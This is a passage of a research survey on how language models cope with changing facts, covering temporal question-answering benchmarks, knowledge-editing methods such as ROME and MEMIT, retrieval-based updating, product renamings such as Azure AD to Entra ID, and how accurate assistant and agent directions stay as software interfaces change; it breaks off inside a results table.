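Guessing also accounts for some of the correct choices. Nakshatri and colleagues do not make clear whether 32 to 45 percent is a share of all questions or only of those with an outdated open answer. If it is the latter, and each question had four options, guessing alone would produce 25 percent. A model could also infer the right option without knowing the fact. Cloud services tend to expand, so a model offered 4, 5 and 7 regions for Kendra might reasonably pick 7.

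Still, the old answers interfere. The researchers separately examined the questions where a new fact had replaced an old one and the old one was among the options. On these, GPT-4.1-mini's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 63 to 48 percent for AWS and from 72 to 57 percent for the WHO reports. If the model only lacked knowledge of the subject, it should not choose the old answer more often than any other wrong option.

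Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models store facts they fail to produce. They tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the point where the answer appears and had it continue, or answer a question about the next fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without that text, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning before answering, they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent. The experiment shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence of missing knowledge, but it can't show an old fact crowding out a new one, because none of these facts change.

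Putting a "current date" in the prompt barely helped the models on evolveQA. GPT-5-mini's score on open AWS questions rose from 29.6 to 29.8 percent. Spelling out the subject, topic and detail in question helped more, raising scores by up to 11 points. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a much stronger effect of dates. A date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of cases, but the paper counts only cases in which the model had already shown it could produce that fact.

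Most of the models in evolveQA are now old. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on different questions and found accuracy at or near the maximum for long-settled changes. For recent changes, accuracy was 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 percent for a small Qwen model. Recent changes are still harder, as one would expect if the training data contains less text about the newer fact.

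### Offices and football clubs

The models scored much higher on a benchmark about famous subjects. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 1,640 questions about who held an office or which club an athlete played for at a given time. The questions covered 132 countries, companies, organisations and athletes. GPT-4o, the best model, named the right person or club 72 percent of the time when the question gave a single date and 76 percent when it gave the whole period, such as 1 September 1997 to 23 August 2011 for Steve Jobs at Apple. Across models, accuracy with whole periods averaged about 80 percent for heads of state but only 56 percent for company chiefs and 26 percent for heads of other organisations. This supports Nakshatri and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks about famous subjects make models look better than they are.

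Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a paragraph that was accurate for a different date from the one the question was about. When the question was about the past and the paragraph described the present, GPT-4o's score fell from 72 to 57 percent, and that of Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, fell from 48 to 10 percent. Removing the dates from the paragraph lowered GPT-4o's score to 46 percent. Outdated text can also mislead much stronger models. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

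EvolveBench marks only the name in the answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) also checks any dates the model gives to support its answer, and finds that marking only the answer misses many responses with wrong dates.

### Names that stay put

Nearly all of these tests keep the name fixed and change an attribute of the thing it names. TempLAMA's nine relations cover sports teams, positions held, employers, political parties, head coaches, education, chairpersons, heads of government and owners, but none records what a thing is called. The records also can't distinguish a renaming from a real change in the answer. One TempLAMA query is about Nigel Farage's party, which changed from the UK Independence Party to the Brexit Party in 2019. In 2021 the Brexit Party was renamed Reform UK, which a list of dated answers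 would show as another change of party.

Nakshatri and colleagues removed variation in names so that they would not miss documents that used different names for the same thing. They had Claude give each product or disease one standard name, then grouped all mentions of it. This is sensible for studying attributes, but it leaves renaming out of the test. The method could also fail when a name is reused. If it grouped announcements about the Codex model with those about the Codex agent, the difference in how much text each can read at once would look like an upgrade to one product.

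EvolveBench comes closest to testing what a name refers to with its questions about dates before a thing existed, for which the correct answer is "Unknown". Several states preceded the present Federal Republic of Germany, so Zhu and colleagues had to decide when the Germany in their questions began. GPT-4o answered 98 percent of these early-date questions correctly. But a name that referred to nothing at the earlier date is easier to handle than one that referred to something else, for which "Unknown" would be wrong.

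Suppose company N makes bicycles. Ruiz ran it until 2022, and Cole runs it now. A model that still answers "Ruiz" to "Who runs N?" has one fact wrong, but it can correctly describe N as a bicycle maker when asked "What is N?"

Now suppose instead that the bicycle maker closed in 2024, and that in 2025 a battery company founded by Okafor and run by Shah took over the name. The time-stamped facts would be:

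| Subject | Relation | Object | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | chief executive | Cole | 2022 | 2024 |
| N | chief executive | Shah | 2025 | (none) |

These rows look like an ordinary change of chief executive after a vacancy. A model could learn from them to answer "Shah", get full marks, and still describe N as a bicycle maker.

The right answer to "Who founded N?" changed from Moreau to Okafor in 2025 because N came to mean a different company. Neither company's founder can change, so an annotator for FreshQA would reasonably put the question in the never-changing group. The right answer for the release date of Codex changed in the same way.

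In the notation of the first section, the answer to a question about N is f(ref(N, t₁), t₂). The first date determines which company the name refers to, and the second determines which fact about that company applies. If a name always refers to the same company, t₁ makes no difference and a benchmark can ignore it. After a reassignment, a question may need two different dates. Someone with an old N bicycle may ask in 2026 who runs the company that made it. Here t₁ is when the bicycle was made, t₂ is 2026, and the answer is that nobody runs it. Adding "as of 2026" to "Who runs N?" leaves it unclear whether that date applies to the name, the chief executive or both.

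The time-stamped format could handle this if each company had its own identifier and its name were stored as a dated fact like any other. One row would record that "N" referred to the bicycle maker until 2024, and another that it has referred to the battery company since 2025. A benchmark could then test whether a model answers "What is N?" correctly for a given date.

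## Editing a model's facts, and why names resist it, 2022 to 2026

Developers can correct a model's outdated answers by training it again on newer text, but this takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge editing* takes less. It changes one chosen fact in a trained model and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Researchers have mostly tried it on facts like those in the last section, such as who holds an office. Names are harder to edit, and the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), shows why.

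### How ROME changes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues began *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by looking for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". Then they ran the same prompt with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If that made "Seattle" likely again, the restored state was important for recalling the fact.

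Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, the MLPs accounted for far more of the recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

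ROME uses this to replace a fact (s, r, o) with (s, r, o\*), for example (Space Needle, city, Seattle) with (Space Needle, city, Paris). It treats one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a lookup table that maps a vector k, the *key*, to another vector Wk, the *value*. The key represents the subject, and the value encodes the information the model retrieves about it.

To get the key k\* for "Space Needle", ROME puts the name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token. It then searches for a value v\* that would lead the model to answer "Paris". Finally, it changes the matrix:

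Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and the raised T turns a column into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number, so Λ is a column vector that points from the current output, Wk\*, towards the desired one, v\*. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, the new value for this key.

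The formula also determines what happens to every other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + ρ(v\* − Wk\*), where ρ = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

ρ measures how much k overlaps with the edited key. The name receives almost none of the edit when ρ is close to 0 and nearly all of it when ρ is close to 1. The matrix C is meant to keep the overlap small for keys common in ordinary text.

On a standard set of 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time after a ROME edit.

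### One key for a name

The formula suggests that ROME will have difficulty with both renaming and reassignment. This is an inference from how the method works, and the experiments below test only parts of it.

When Microsoft renamed Azure Active Directory to Entra ID, everything a model had learned about the service was stored under the key for the old name. The new name produces a different key, and the two keys need not overlap much if the model has never seen the names together. An editor working one fact at a time would have to write every fact again under the new key, including what the service does, who sells it and what it works with. The service is also the object of other facts, such as (Microsoft, sells, Azure Active Directory). These are stored under the keys of other subjects, so each needs its own edit before the model will use the new name in its answers.

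A possible shortcut is to set the new name's value to whatever W returns for the old name. This would copy everything from that one layer at once, but Meng and colleagues think the model accumulates information about a subject over several middle layers. The shortcut would also cause trouble for a name like X, whose key already leads to facts about a letter.

In a reassignment the name stays the same, so there is only one key. For the Codex of 2022 the table should return v_old, and for the Codex of 2026 it should return v_new. But Wk can't equal both. If a table of this kind has to fit p examples with the old value and q examples with the new one, the value with the smallest squared error is their weighted average:

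Wk = (p·v_old + q·v_new) / (p + q)

With 900 old examples and 100 new ones, the result is nine tenths old. An entity linker's prior has the same bias.

The text before a name can help distinguish its meanings, because the key varies somewhat with that text. The year can affect the key in "In 2022, Codex was" but not in "What was Codex in 2022?", because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In the second case, the value would have to carry information about both products, and later layers would have to choose between them once the year appeared. Models can learn to do this in ordinary training, as they do for "Amazon" the company and the river. ROME instead averages the key over random texts so that the edit will hold whatever comes before the name.

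ROME's search for v\* adds another obstacle. It tries to make the new answer likely, but it also penalises any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a". Meng and colleagues added this penalty to prevent what they call "essence drift". The penalty makes sense for the Space Needle, which should still be a tower after an edit moves it to Paris. But when a name like Codex is reassigned, the edit first needs to change how the model continues "Codex is a", which the penalty discourages.

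Repeated edits to the same name can also undo one another. After a second edit at the same key, the table returns exactly the second value. The first edit survives only if the search for the second value happened to preserve it. Turning the last section's bicycle maker into a battery company would require a series of such edits to change its founder, products and history.

### Names the model already knows

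Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether an edit reaches a subject's other names. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks the consequences of an edit as well as the edited fact. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also list Prince as that person's sibling and leave Prince's mother unchanged. It should also give the new sibling when the question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson, which Cohen and colleagues call *subject aliasing*.

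Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 percent for every combination of model, editing method and data. Other consequences were harder, and the three editing methods, including ROME, averaged only 38 to 66 percent across all the tests.

The alias result applies only to names that a model could already identify, because Cohen and colleagues kept only the questions that it had answered correctly before the edit. To answer a question about "Prince Roger Nelson" correctly, the model must already have connected that name with Prince. In the notation above, the two names probably have keys that overlap heavily, so one edit affects both. Questions about a product name coined after the model's knowledge cutoff would be filtered out.

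Some of the success may also come from edits that are too broad. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 correctly answered only 37.6 percent of the questions about the subject's other facts that should have stayed the same, down from 100 percent before the edit. If an edit disturbs most of what a model recalls about a name, it may well affect the name's aliases too.

Models were worse at working out the consequences of an edit when the subject was well known. After ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. A popular subject has more facts that depend on one another, and the same is likely true of a famous product that gets a new name.

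Cohen and colleagues got better results without changing the weights, by putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA.

### Edits that produce a different person

Most editing tests look only at the next few words after a prompt. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tests whole passages written by edited models. For example, after an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote one article about the tower and another about the Champ de Mars, the park where it actually stands. Raters then judged whether the passages reflected the edit, kept other facts right and were consistent with each other. The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate such ratings so that they could evaluate more passages.

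Human raters scored Llama 2's passages about the edited subject on a seven-point scale. After a ROME edit, the passages scored 5.4 for reflecting the edit, compared with 2.2 when there was no edit. Their score for keeping other facts right fell from 3.5 to 1.9. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, had nearly the same scores. These ratings are rough because the raters agreed only weakly. Short tests did not reveal the damage to other facts, and their scores had almost no correlation with how well the passages kept those facts right.

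Rosati and colleagues also read 200 of the lowest-rated passages and found cases of what they call entity drift. One MEMIT edit changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The model then wrote about a Russian cosplayer called Paul Guimard, born in the 1980s, while its other passage still described the original man. The edit was meant to change a fact about Guimard, but in effect it gave his name to a second person. Another edit placed Milan in Japan. The resulting passage first described Milan as being in Japan, then used "Milan" as another name for Tokyo, and finally described only Tokyo.

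These examples show that a model can accommodate a new fact by changing whom or what the name refers to. This is a fairly reasonable response to the edit, since a Paul Guimard born in Russia is probably not the French writer. The examples come from the worst passages, so they don't show how often such drift happens.

### One event, many facts

If a renaming or takeover requires dozens of separate edits, it would be simpler to tell the model what happened and let it work out the rest. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called ELKEN. In one example, Lionel Messi moves from Inter Miami to Inter Milan. The model should then change his club, his league and his place of work. It should also stop naming Messi as captain of Inter Miami and answer "unknown", because the event doesn't identify the new captain.

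The researchers wrote templates for 16 types of event, worked out by hand which facts each would change, and filled in names from Wikidata to produce 841 invented events. They could not test ROME and MEMIT, because these methods need a single subject, relation and object. Models trained directly on the event descriptions answered at most 4.7 percent of the factual questions correctly. GPT-4 with the event in its prompt did best, answering 73.5 percent of the questions correctly, but it got every factual question right for only 39.0 percent of the events.

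GPT-4 was correct on 79.9 percent of the questions with a definite new answer and 63.6 percent of those whose answer had become unknown. The gap matters for names that come to mean something else through a merger, as Da Nang did. An announcement may give the new borders but not the new population, which leaves the model with no replacement for the old figure.

Some questions also required background knowledge, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. GPT-4 could recall 95.7 percent of this knowledge when asked directly, but correctly answered only 62.0 percent of the questions that depended on it. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment shows that a model can know about an event and the related facts and still fail to combine them.

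### Keeping the old fact

Someone who updates a name usually wants the model to keep the old meaning too, for questions about the past. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) checked whether editing allows this for ordinary facts that have changed. They distinguish correcting an error, after which the old answer is no longer needed, from updating a fact that was once true.

The AToKe benchmark has 8,820 series of dated facts, such as successive heads of government. For each series, researchers found the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall, edited the model to give the next one, and then asked it about both periods. They added dates to the sentences used for the edits, so the editing methods had the information needed to keep the two facts apart.

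After one ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new fact 99.99 percent of the time and the old one 2.41 percent, even though the questions stated the period. When questions used words such as "previous" instead of dates, it gave the old fact 1.56 percent of the time. This is the expected result if the edit ties a single new value to the subject's key and the date makes little difference.

Yin and colleagues then tried writing both the old and new facts into the model. Their addition, METO, first prompts the model for its existing fact, then edits in both facts with their dates. It also edits the model to predict the dates, for example that Donald Trump's first term ran from 2017 to 2021. With METO, ROME's score on old facts rose to 20.25 percent, and its score on new ones stayed at 99.95 percent. MEMIT reached 30.31 percent on old facts, but its score on new ones fell from 99.66 to 86.4 percent.

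Dates help, but even with METO the edited models lost most of the old facts. A reused name would be a harder case, since each of these edits put only one old fact at risk.

### Lower scores under realistic tests

The near-perfect scores for new facts depended on how researchers tested the models. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual tests with a more realistic one.

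Testers usually give the model the exact prompt used for the edit. They also use *teacher forcing*, supplying the correct previous words at every step of the answer. Suppose the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Pablo". It still receives "Horacio" before it predicts the next word, so it can get credit for "Coppola". The testers then cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides any errors the model would have added, and give partial credit for matching words.

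In the realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model continues from its own words and stops by itself, and another language model judges the whole answer. Yang and colleagues applied both tests to six editing methods on three models, making each edit on a fresh copy. They used two established benchmarks and a new one, QAEdit, drawn from ordinary question-answering collections. These were the average success rates:

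| Benchmark | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

Scores fell sharply on the older benchmarks too, so the new questions were not the main cause. Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing and cutting off the answers inflated the scores most.

The averages combine methods with very different results. On QAEdit with Llama 3, ROME fell from 98.7 to 69.1 percent, which is still a useful success rate for one edit. GRACE, a method that stores edits in added components, fell from 99.9 to 1.8 percent, mostly because its models gave the right answer and then added wrong information.

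Results were much worse when Yang and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate was about 10 percent. This is a serious problem for renaming if each fact about each renamed thing needs its own edit, because renaming fifty products with twenty facts each would require 1,000 edits.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether an edited model had learned a fact or only a link between two words. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to write "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

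Liu and colleagues tested nine related methods, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also reversed the experiment by editing a model with the negative sentence, "is not English", and then asking the positive question. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B, edited with MEMIT, produced the edited word. A model that handled the edit correctly would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

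| Dataset | Positive edit, positive question | Positive edit, negated question | Negated edit, positive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Their results support this for three of the datasets but not for Wiki-CounterFact, where the negated question produced the edited word in only 4 to 8 percent of cases with any method. Language models can also be poor at negation without any editing, so the fairest comparison would be with how an unedited model completes "is not" for a fact it already knows.

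In a second test, they asked edited models whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the edited word in 93.4 percent of cases on Multi-CounterFact but judged only 37.3 percent of the corresponding statements true. Because "true" was always the right answer, a model that tended to answer "false" would do badly whatever it had learned. Even so, a user who asked both questions would often get contradictory answers.

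Both tests are relevant to names that change meaning. If an edit makes a model write "English" after "Darrieux" almost regardless of whether the next word is "is" or "is not", an edit about "Codex" may likewise take effect almost regardless of whether "in 2022" follows the name. Yin and colleagues' results on dated questions are consistent with this.

### Editing compared with retrieval

The alternative to editing is *retrieval*, which leaves the weights alone and gives the model documents or search results to answer from. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for comparing editing with retrieval and with further training. It has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs from real changes to Wikidata, and new changes can be added automatically. Earlier benchmarks were mostly small or used invented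 facts.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, made a similar comparison with dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, another name for answering with retrieved documents.) They asked about single new facts, such as who was the world's richest person on a certain day, and about facts from several dates. They also asked historical questions about the years before 2024, to find out what the model had lost. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose knowledge cutoff was December 2023:

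| Method | Historical | Single new fact | Several dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 10.8% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Further training (LoRA) | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Time-aware retrieval (Chronos) | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% |

ROME left the model worse at new facts than it was with no update. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that editing fails when edits accumulate. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, taught the model many single facts but hardly helped it combine them.

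The comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because Liu, Cao and Li wrote the questions about new facts from the same collection that the retrieval system searched. In ordinary use, the right document may be missing. But ROME and MEMIT also received the new facts and could not use them.

Ordinary retrieval did as badly as ROME on historical questions, but for a different reason. The document collection contained nothing from before 2024, so a question about 2014 retrieved newer facts, and the model gave those instead of answers it could otherwise recall. These errors are easier to undo than an edit because the weights are unchanged, and removing the misleading documents restores the old answer.

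Chronos, the researchers' own system, avoids most of this by taking dates into account. It works out which period a question is about, then scores each stored fact:

Score = α·sim + (1 − α)·exp(−Δ/τ)

Here sim is the similarity in meaning between the fact and an entity named in the question, and Δ is the fact's distance in time from the period the question covers, or zero if the fact falls within that period. The setting τ controls how quickly the score falls as Δ grows, and α sets the balance between meaning and time. Chronos also prompts the model for facts about the period from its training and puts these older facts on a timeline with the retrieved ones. Without this step, the historical score of GPT-4o, another tested model, fell from 64.0 to 6.3 percent.

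A date term like this should help when the two meanings of a reused name are hard to tell apart by wording. But Chronos then links all facts that mention the same entity into one history. If it identifies entities by name, it could merge the two Codex products, as evolveQA's grouping might.

Retrieval also has problems that dates do not fix. For example, a model can follow its memory instead of the documentation for a programming library, or search results can mix old and new passages about a province.

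### Newer tests and external memory

Researchers who work on editing have responded partly with broader tests. Of the eleven benchmarks compared in *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), only UniEdit itself and RippleEdits test whether an edit carries over to other names for the subject. WikiBigEdit, though large, does not. UniEdit has 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge and can combine difficulties in one question, such as an alias and several steps of reasoning. Because an alias is another name for the same thing, these questions are closer to renaming than to reassignment. Wikidata's alias lists also don't record when people used each name.

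In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built CRAFT, a benchmark they can keep updating, from official Chinese statistics and company accounts. The five models they checked knew at most 1.8 percent of the figures in advance. CRAFT tests aliases by replacing an indicator's name with another term from a hand-made list. It also measures temporal locality, meaning whether an edit leaves knowledge outside its scope undisturbed. This is closer to what *History Matters* found missing, but a model succeeds by giving the same answer as before the edit, whether or not that answer was correct. A high score would therefore show that an edit did little damage, but not that the model knows the past.

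Tang and colleagues found that ROME and similar methods deteriorated on CRAFT as edits accumulated. Their own method, KEDAS, does not change any weights when a new fact arrives. They train an added set of weights once, to teach the model how to use edits supplied in the prompt. KEDAS then stores each new fact outside the model in three forms: a question with its answer, a plain statement, and a statement with an alias. For Microsoft's total assets, the third form would use "MSFT" instead of "Microsoft". When a question arrives, a search finds possible edits and a filter removes irrelevant ones. If any remain, the model answers with them and the added weights. Otherwise, the original model answers alone. Tang and colleagues report that KEDAS did much better than earlier methods on both CRAFT and older benchmarks.

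This is a good answer to the problems with ROME, but it moves the new facts out of the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues classify methods with an external store as retrieval and exclude them from their criticism. Storing the alias explicitly also makes renaming much easier, because a single entry can give both names and the date of the change. The entry has to come from someone who knows about the renaming, since a language model that writes aliases from memory can't supply a name coined after its cutoff.

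An external store can also hold two dated entries for a reassigned name such as Codex, like the rows suggested for company N in the last section. In ROME's table, both would share a single key, and one would overwrite the other. For a question about Codex in 2022, the system can choose the first entry by its date. If a user asks only "How do I get access to Codex?", both entries match the name, and the system needs another way to choose the agent.

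## Rebranded products and moved menus, 2023 to 2026

Vendors usually publish the details that an external store needs to handle a rebrand. On 11 July 2023, Microsoft announced that Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), its service for managing who can sign in to an organisation's systems, would become Microsoft Entra ID. The new name began to appear in its products on 15 August, Microsoft renamed the plans for sale on 1 October, and most of the remaining text changed by the end of the year. This was a renaming, with no change to features, prices or licence terms, but for about four months customers could see either name on their screens.

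Swapping one string for the other would still produce errors, as these entries from Microsoft's guidance show:

| Old name | Name after the change |
|---|---|
| Azure AD | Microsoft Entra ID |
| Azure AD Conditional Access | Microsoft Entra Conditional Access |
| Azure AD managed identities | Managed identities for Azure resources |
| Azure AD federation services | Active Directory Federation Services |
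| Azure AD B2C | Azure AD B2C |

"Entra" without "ID" is the name of a product family that Microsoft launched in 2022. Commands in PowerShell, a tool for administrators, kept "AzureAD" in their names. Windows Server Active Directory, a separate product that organisations run on their own machines, also kept its name. Microsoft rebranded Azure Active Directory partly because people confused it with the Windows Server product, so an assistant that changed every "Active Directory" to "Entra ID" would bring the confusion back.

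On 8 February 2024, Google announced that it was renaming its chatbot Bard to Gemini (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). Google had presented an AI model called Gemini the previous December (Jud, 2024, *Google AI*). The model kept its name, so "Gemini" now refers to both the model and the chatbot. The question "When did Gemini come out?" now has two answers, because the chatbot is older than the model and was called Bard for its first year.

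"Copilot" also refers to several current products, including GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside office programs such as Word and Excel. Adding a date to "How do I turn off Copilot?" therefore doesn't clarify which one the user means. A model may give accurate, up-to-date directions for the wrong product, whereas old directions for a product that was simply renamed, such as Entra ID, are at least for the right one.

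### Why directions go out of date

A rebrand changes the words on the screen, so directions that begin "Open the Azure AD admin center" now need a different first step. Vendors also move controls without renaming anything. *MAGNET* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps, calls these two kinds of change *appearance drift*, where a control looks different but does the same thing, and *workflow drift*, where the steps to reach a goal change.

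An answer about a chief executive contains one fact. Directions such as "Settings, then Security, then Sign-in" work only if every step is still right. If each step has an independent chance p of having changed since the model learned it, a path of k steps is intact with probability

P(intact) = (1 − p)ᵏ

If each step in a menu path has a 5 percent chance of having changed, a three-step path is intact about 86 percent of the time, a six-step path about 74 percent (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735), and a ten-step path about 60 percent.

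The 5 percent is only an illustration, and real steps don't change independently. A redesign tends to move several controls together, which leaves more paths intact. The path would be intact 95 percent of the time if all six steps always changed together, and 70 percent of the time if no two ever did.

Large changes to websites are common enough to disrupt research. *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026) tested web agents on eight live sites. It repeated the tests during peer review but had to leave out two sites, including Apple's, because of major updates.

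Users may also have different versions on the same day. Some stay on an old release, and vendors often send a new layout to a fraction of users first, which they call a staged rollout. If 60 percent of users have the new layout, correct directions for it will fail the other 40 percent, however recent the assistant's knowledge is. The right path depends on the user's version, and only indirectly on the date. Even the version may not be enough, since *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that apps arrange their screens according to each person's records and past use.

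A default can depend on a user's history in the same way. Version 4 of Helm, a program for installing software on clusters of servers, uses a new default method for new installations, but installations created with Helm 3 keep the old method after an upgrade unless someone switches them. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write user documentation, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote that the new default applied to both, and explained the exception only further down. The benchmark's audit found inaccuracies about matters such as scope, defaults and compatibility in 36.6 percent of submissions, and invented content in only 6.1 percent.

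### How well assistants give directions

No published study seems to have scored an assistant's menu directions against successive versions of an application. The cloud-service questions in evolveQA cover facts such as the number of regions. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) bases its interface questions on screenshots, so it doesn't test whether a model can give directions from memory. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people tried to follow an assistant's directions.

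Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as building an animated project timeline. Each person used two assistants based on GPT-4. One answered from the model alone, and the other also retrieved passages from the software's documentation and suggested better ways to phrase questions. The researchers compared the directions with correct solutions:

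| | PowerPoint | Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of directions, model alone | 37.5% | 45% |
| Accuracy of directions, with documentation | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Share of task completed, model alone | 35% | 40% |
| Share of task completed, with documentation | 45% | 55% |

Documentation made the directions more accurate, but the differences in how much people completed were not statistically significant, and nobody finished a task. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the scores don't distinguish outdated directions from invented ones. One of GPT-4's directions was to choose a "Zigzag" option that PowerPoint did not have.

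Participants were quick to blame themselves when they couldn't follow the directions, even though a missing button should be easier to notice than a wrong fact. The one looking for "Zigzag" wondered why it was up to the user to find it. Six of the 16 suspected that the assistant was describing a different version of the software. Only three recognised that such assistants sometimes give false information.

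Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, tested a newer assistant, AskEase, which helps blind people use a computer with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. AskEase sends GPT-5 a screenshot, the application's name and version, and relevant documentation. Two of the researchers tried 45 tasks in 12 Windows applications with the display off, following AskEase's directions by keyboard. They completed 18 tasks with the first set of directions. When they got stuck, they could ask up to three times for new directions based on the current screen and their recent keystrokes, which brought the total to 43.

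GPT-5's first directions failed in 60 percent of tasks, even though it was given a screenshot at the start. The screenshot doesn't show menus that open later, so the model has to get those steps from documentation or memory. When the documentation had gaps, it sometimes made up steps, such as menu paths for Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. Some failures had nothing to do with outdated knowledge. In Word, for example, the screen reader did not announce which page-number style was left-aligned.

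Chen and colleagues also had 12 blind participants attempt unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. They completed 1.5 of 2 tasks on average with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual search engines and AI tools. One participant asked a chat assistant for help without naming the application and got directions for three or four different text editors.

### Agents that operate the screen

Researchers have measured the effect of interface changes more directly with agents that click and type. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content they could vary. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, under eight variations, for more than 10,000 runs in all. The success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 4 to 63 percent depending on the variation. Claude 4 Sonnet's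 success rate at sending a message ranged from 20 to 75 percent.

These variations included a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text and misleading descriptions. The experiment shows that agents can be sensitive to superficial changes, but it doesn't measure workflow drift because none of the variations moved a setting to another menu. The apps are also simpler than commercial products, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes in its review of such tests.

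In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) varied the steps but kept the content and the 231 goals the same. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web. The search box might be at the bottom of the page in one design and behind an icon in another. People succeeded 97.1 percent of the time with every design.

The agents did much worse, and the form of their input mattered. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can read both text and images, scored between 20.4 and 27.8 percent across the designs when it received each page's underlying code, and between 2.6 and 21.4 percent when it received screenshots with the controls marked. A redesign changes a site's code less than its appearance. But *RealGUINoise* (2026) compared seven agents under interface disturbances and found that structured text alone did not guarantee reliable performance.

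Ishmam and Marino also trained agents on some designs and tested them on others. These are the success rates for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model. Design 1 is the oldest, design 5 resembles current websites, and design 6 is mostly a plain, minimal version:

| Designs used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
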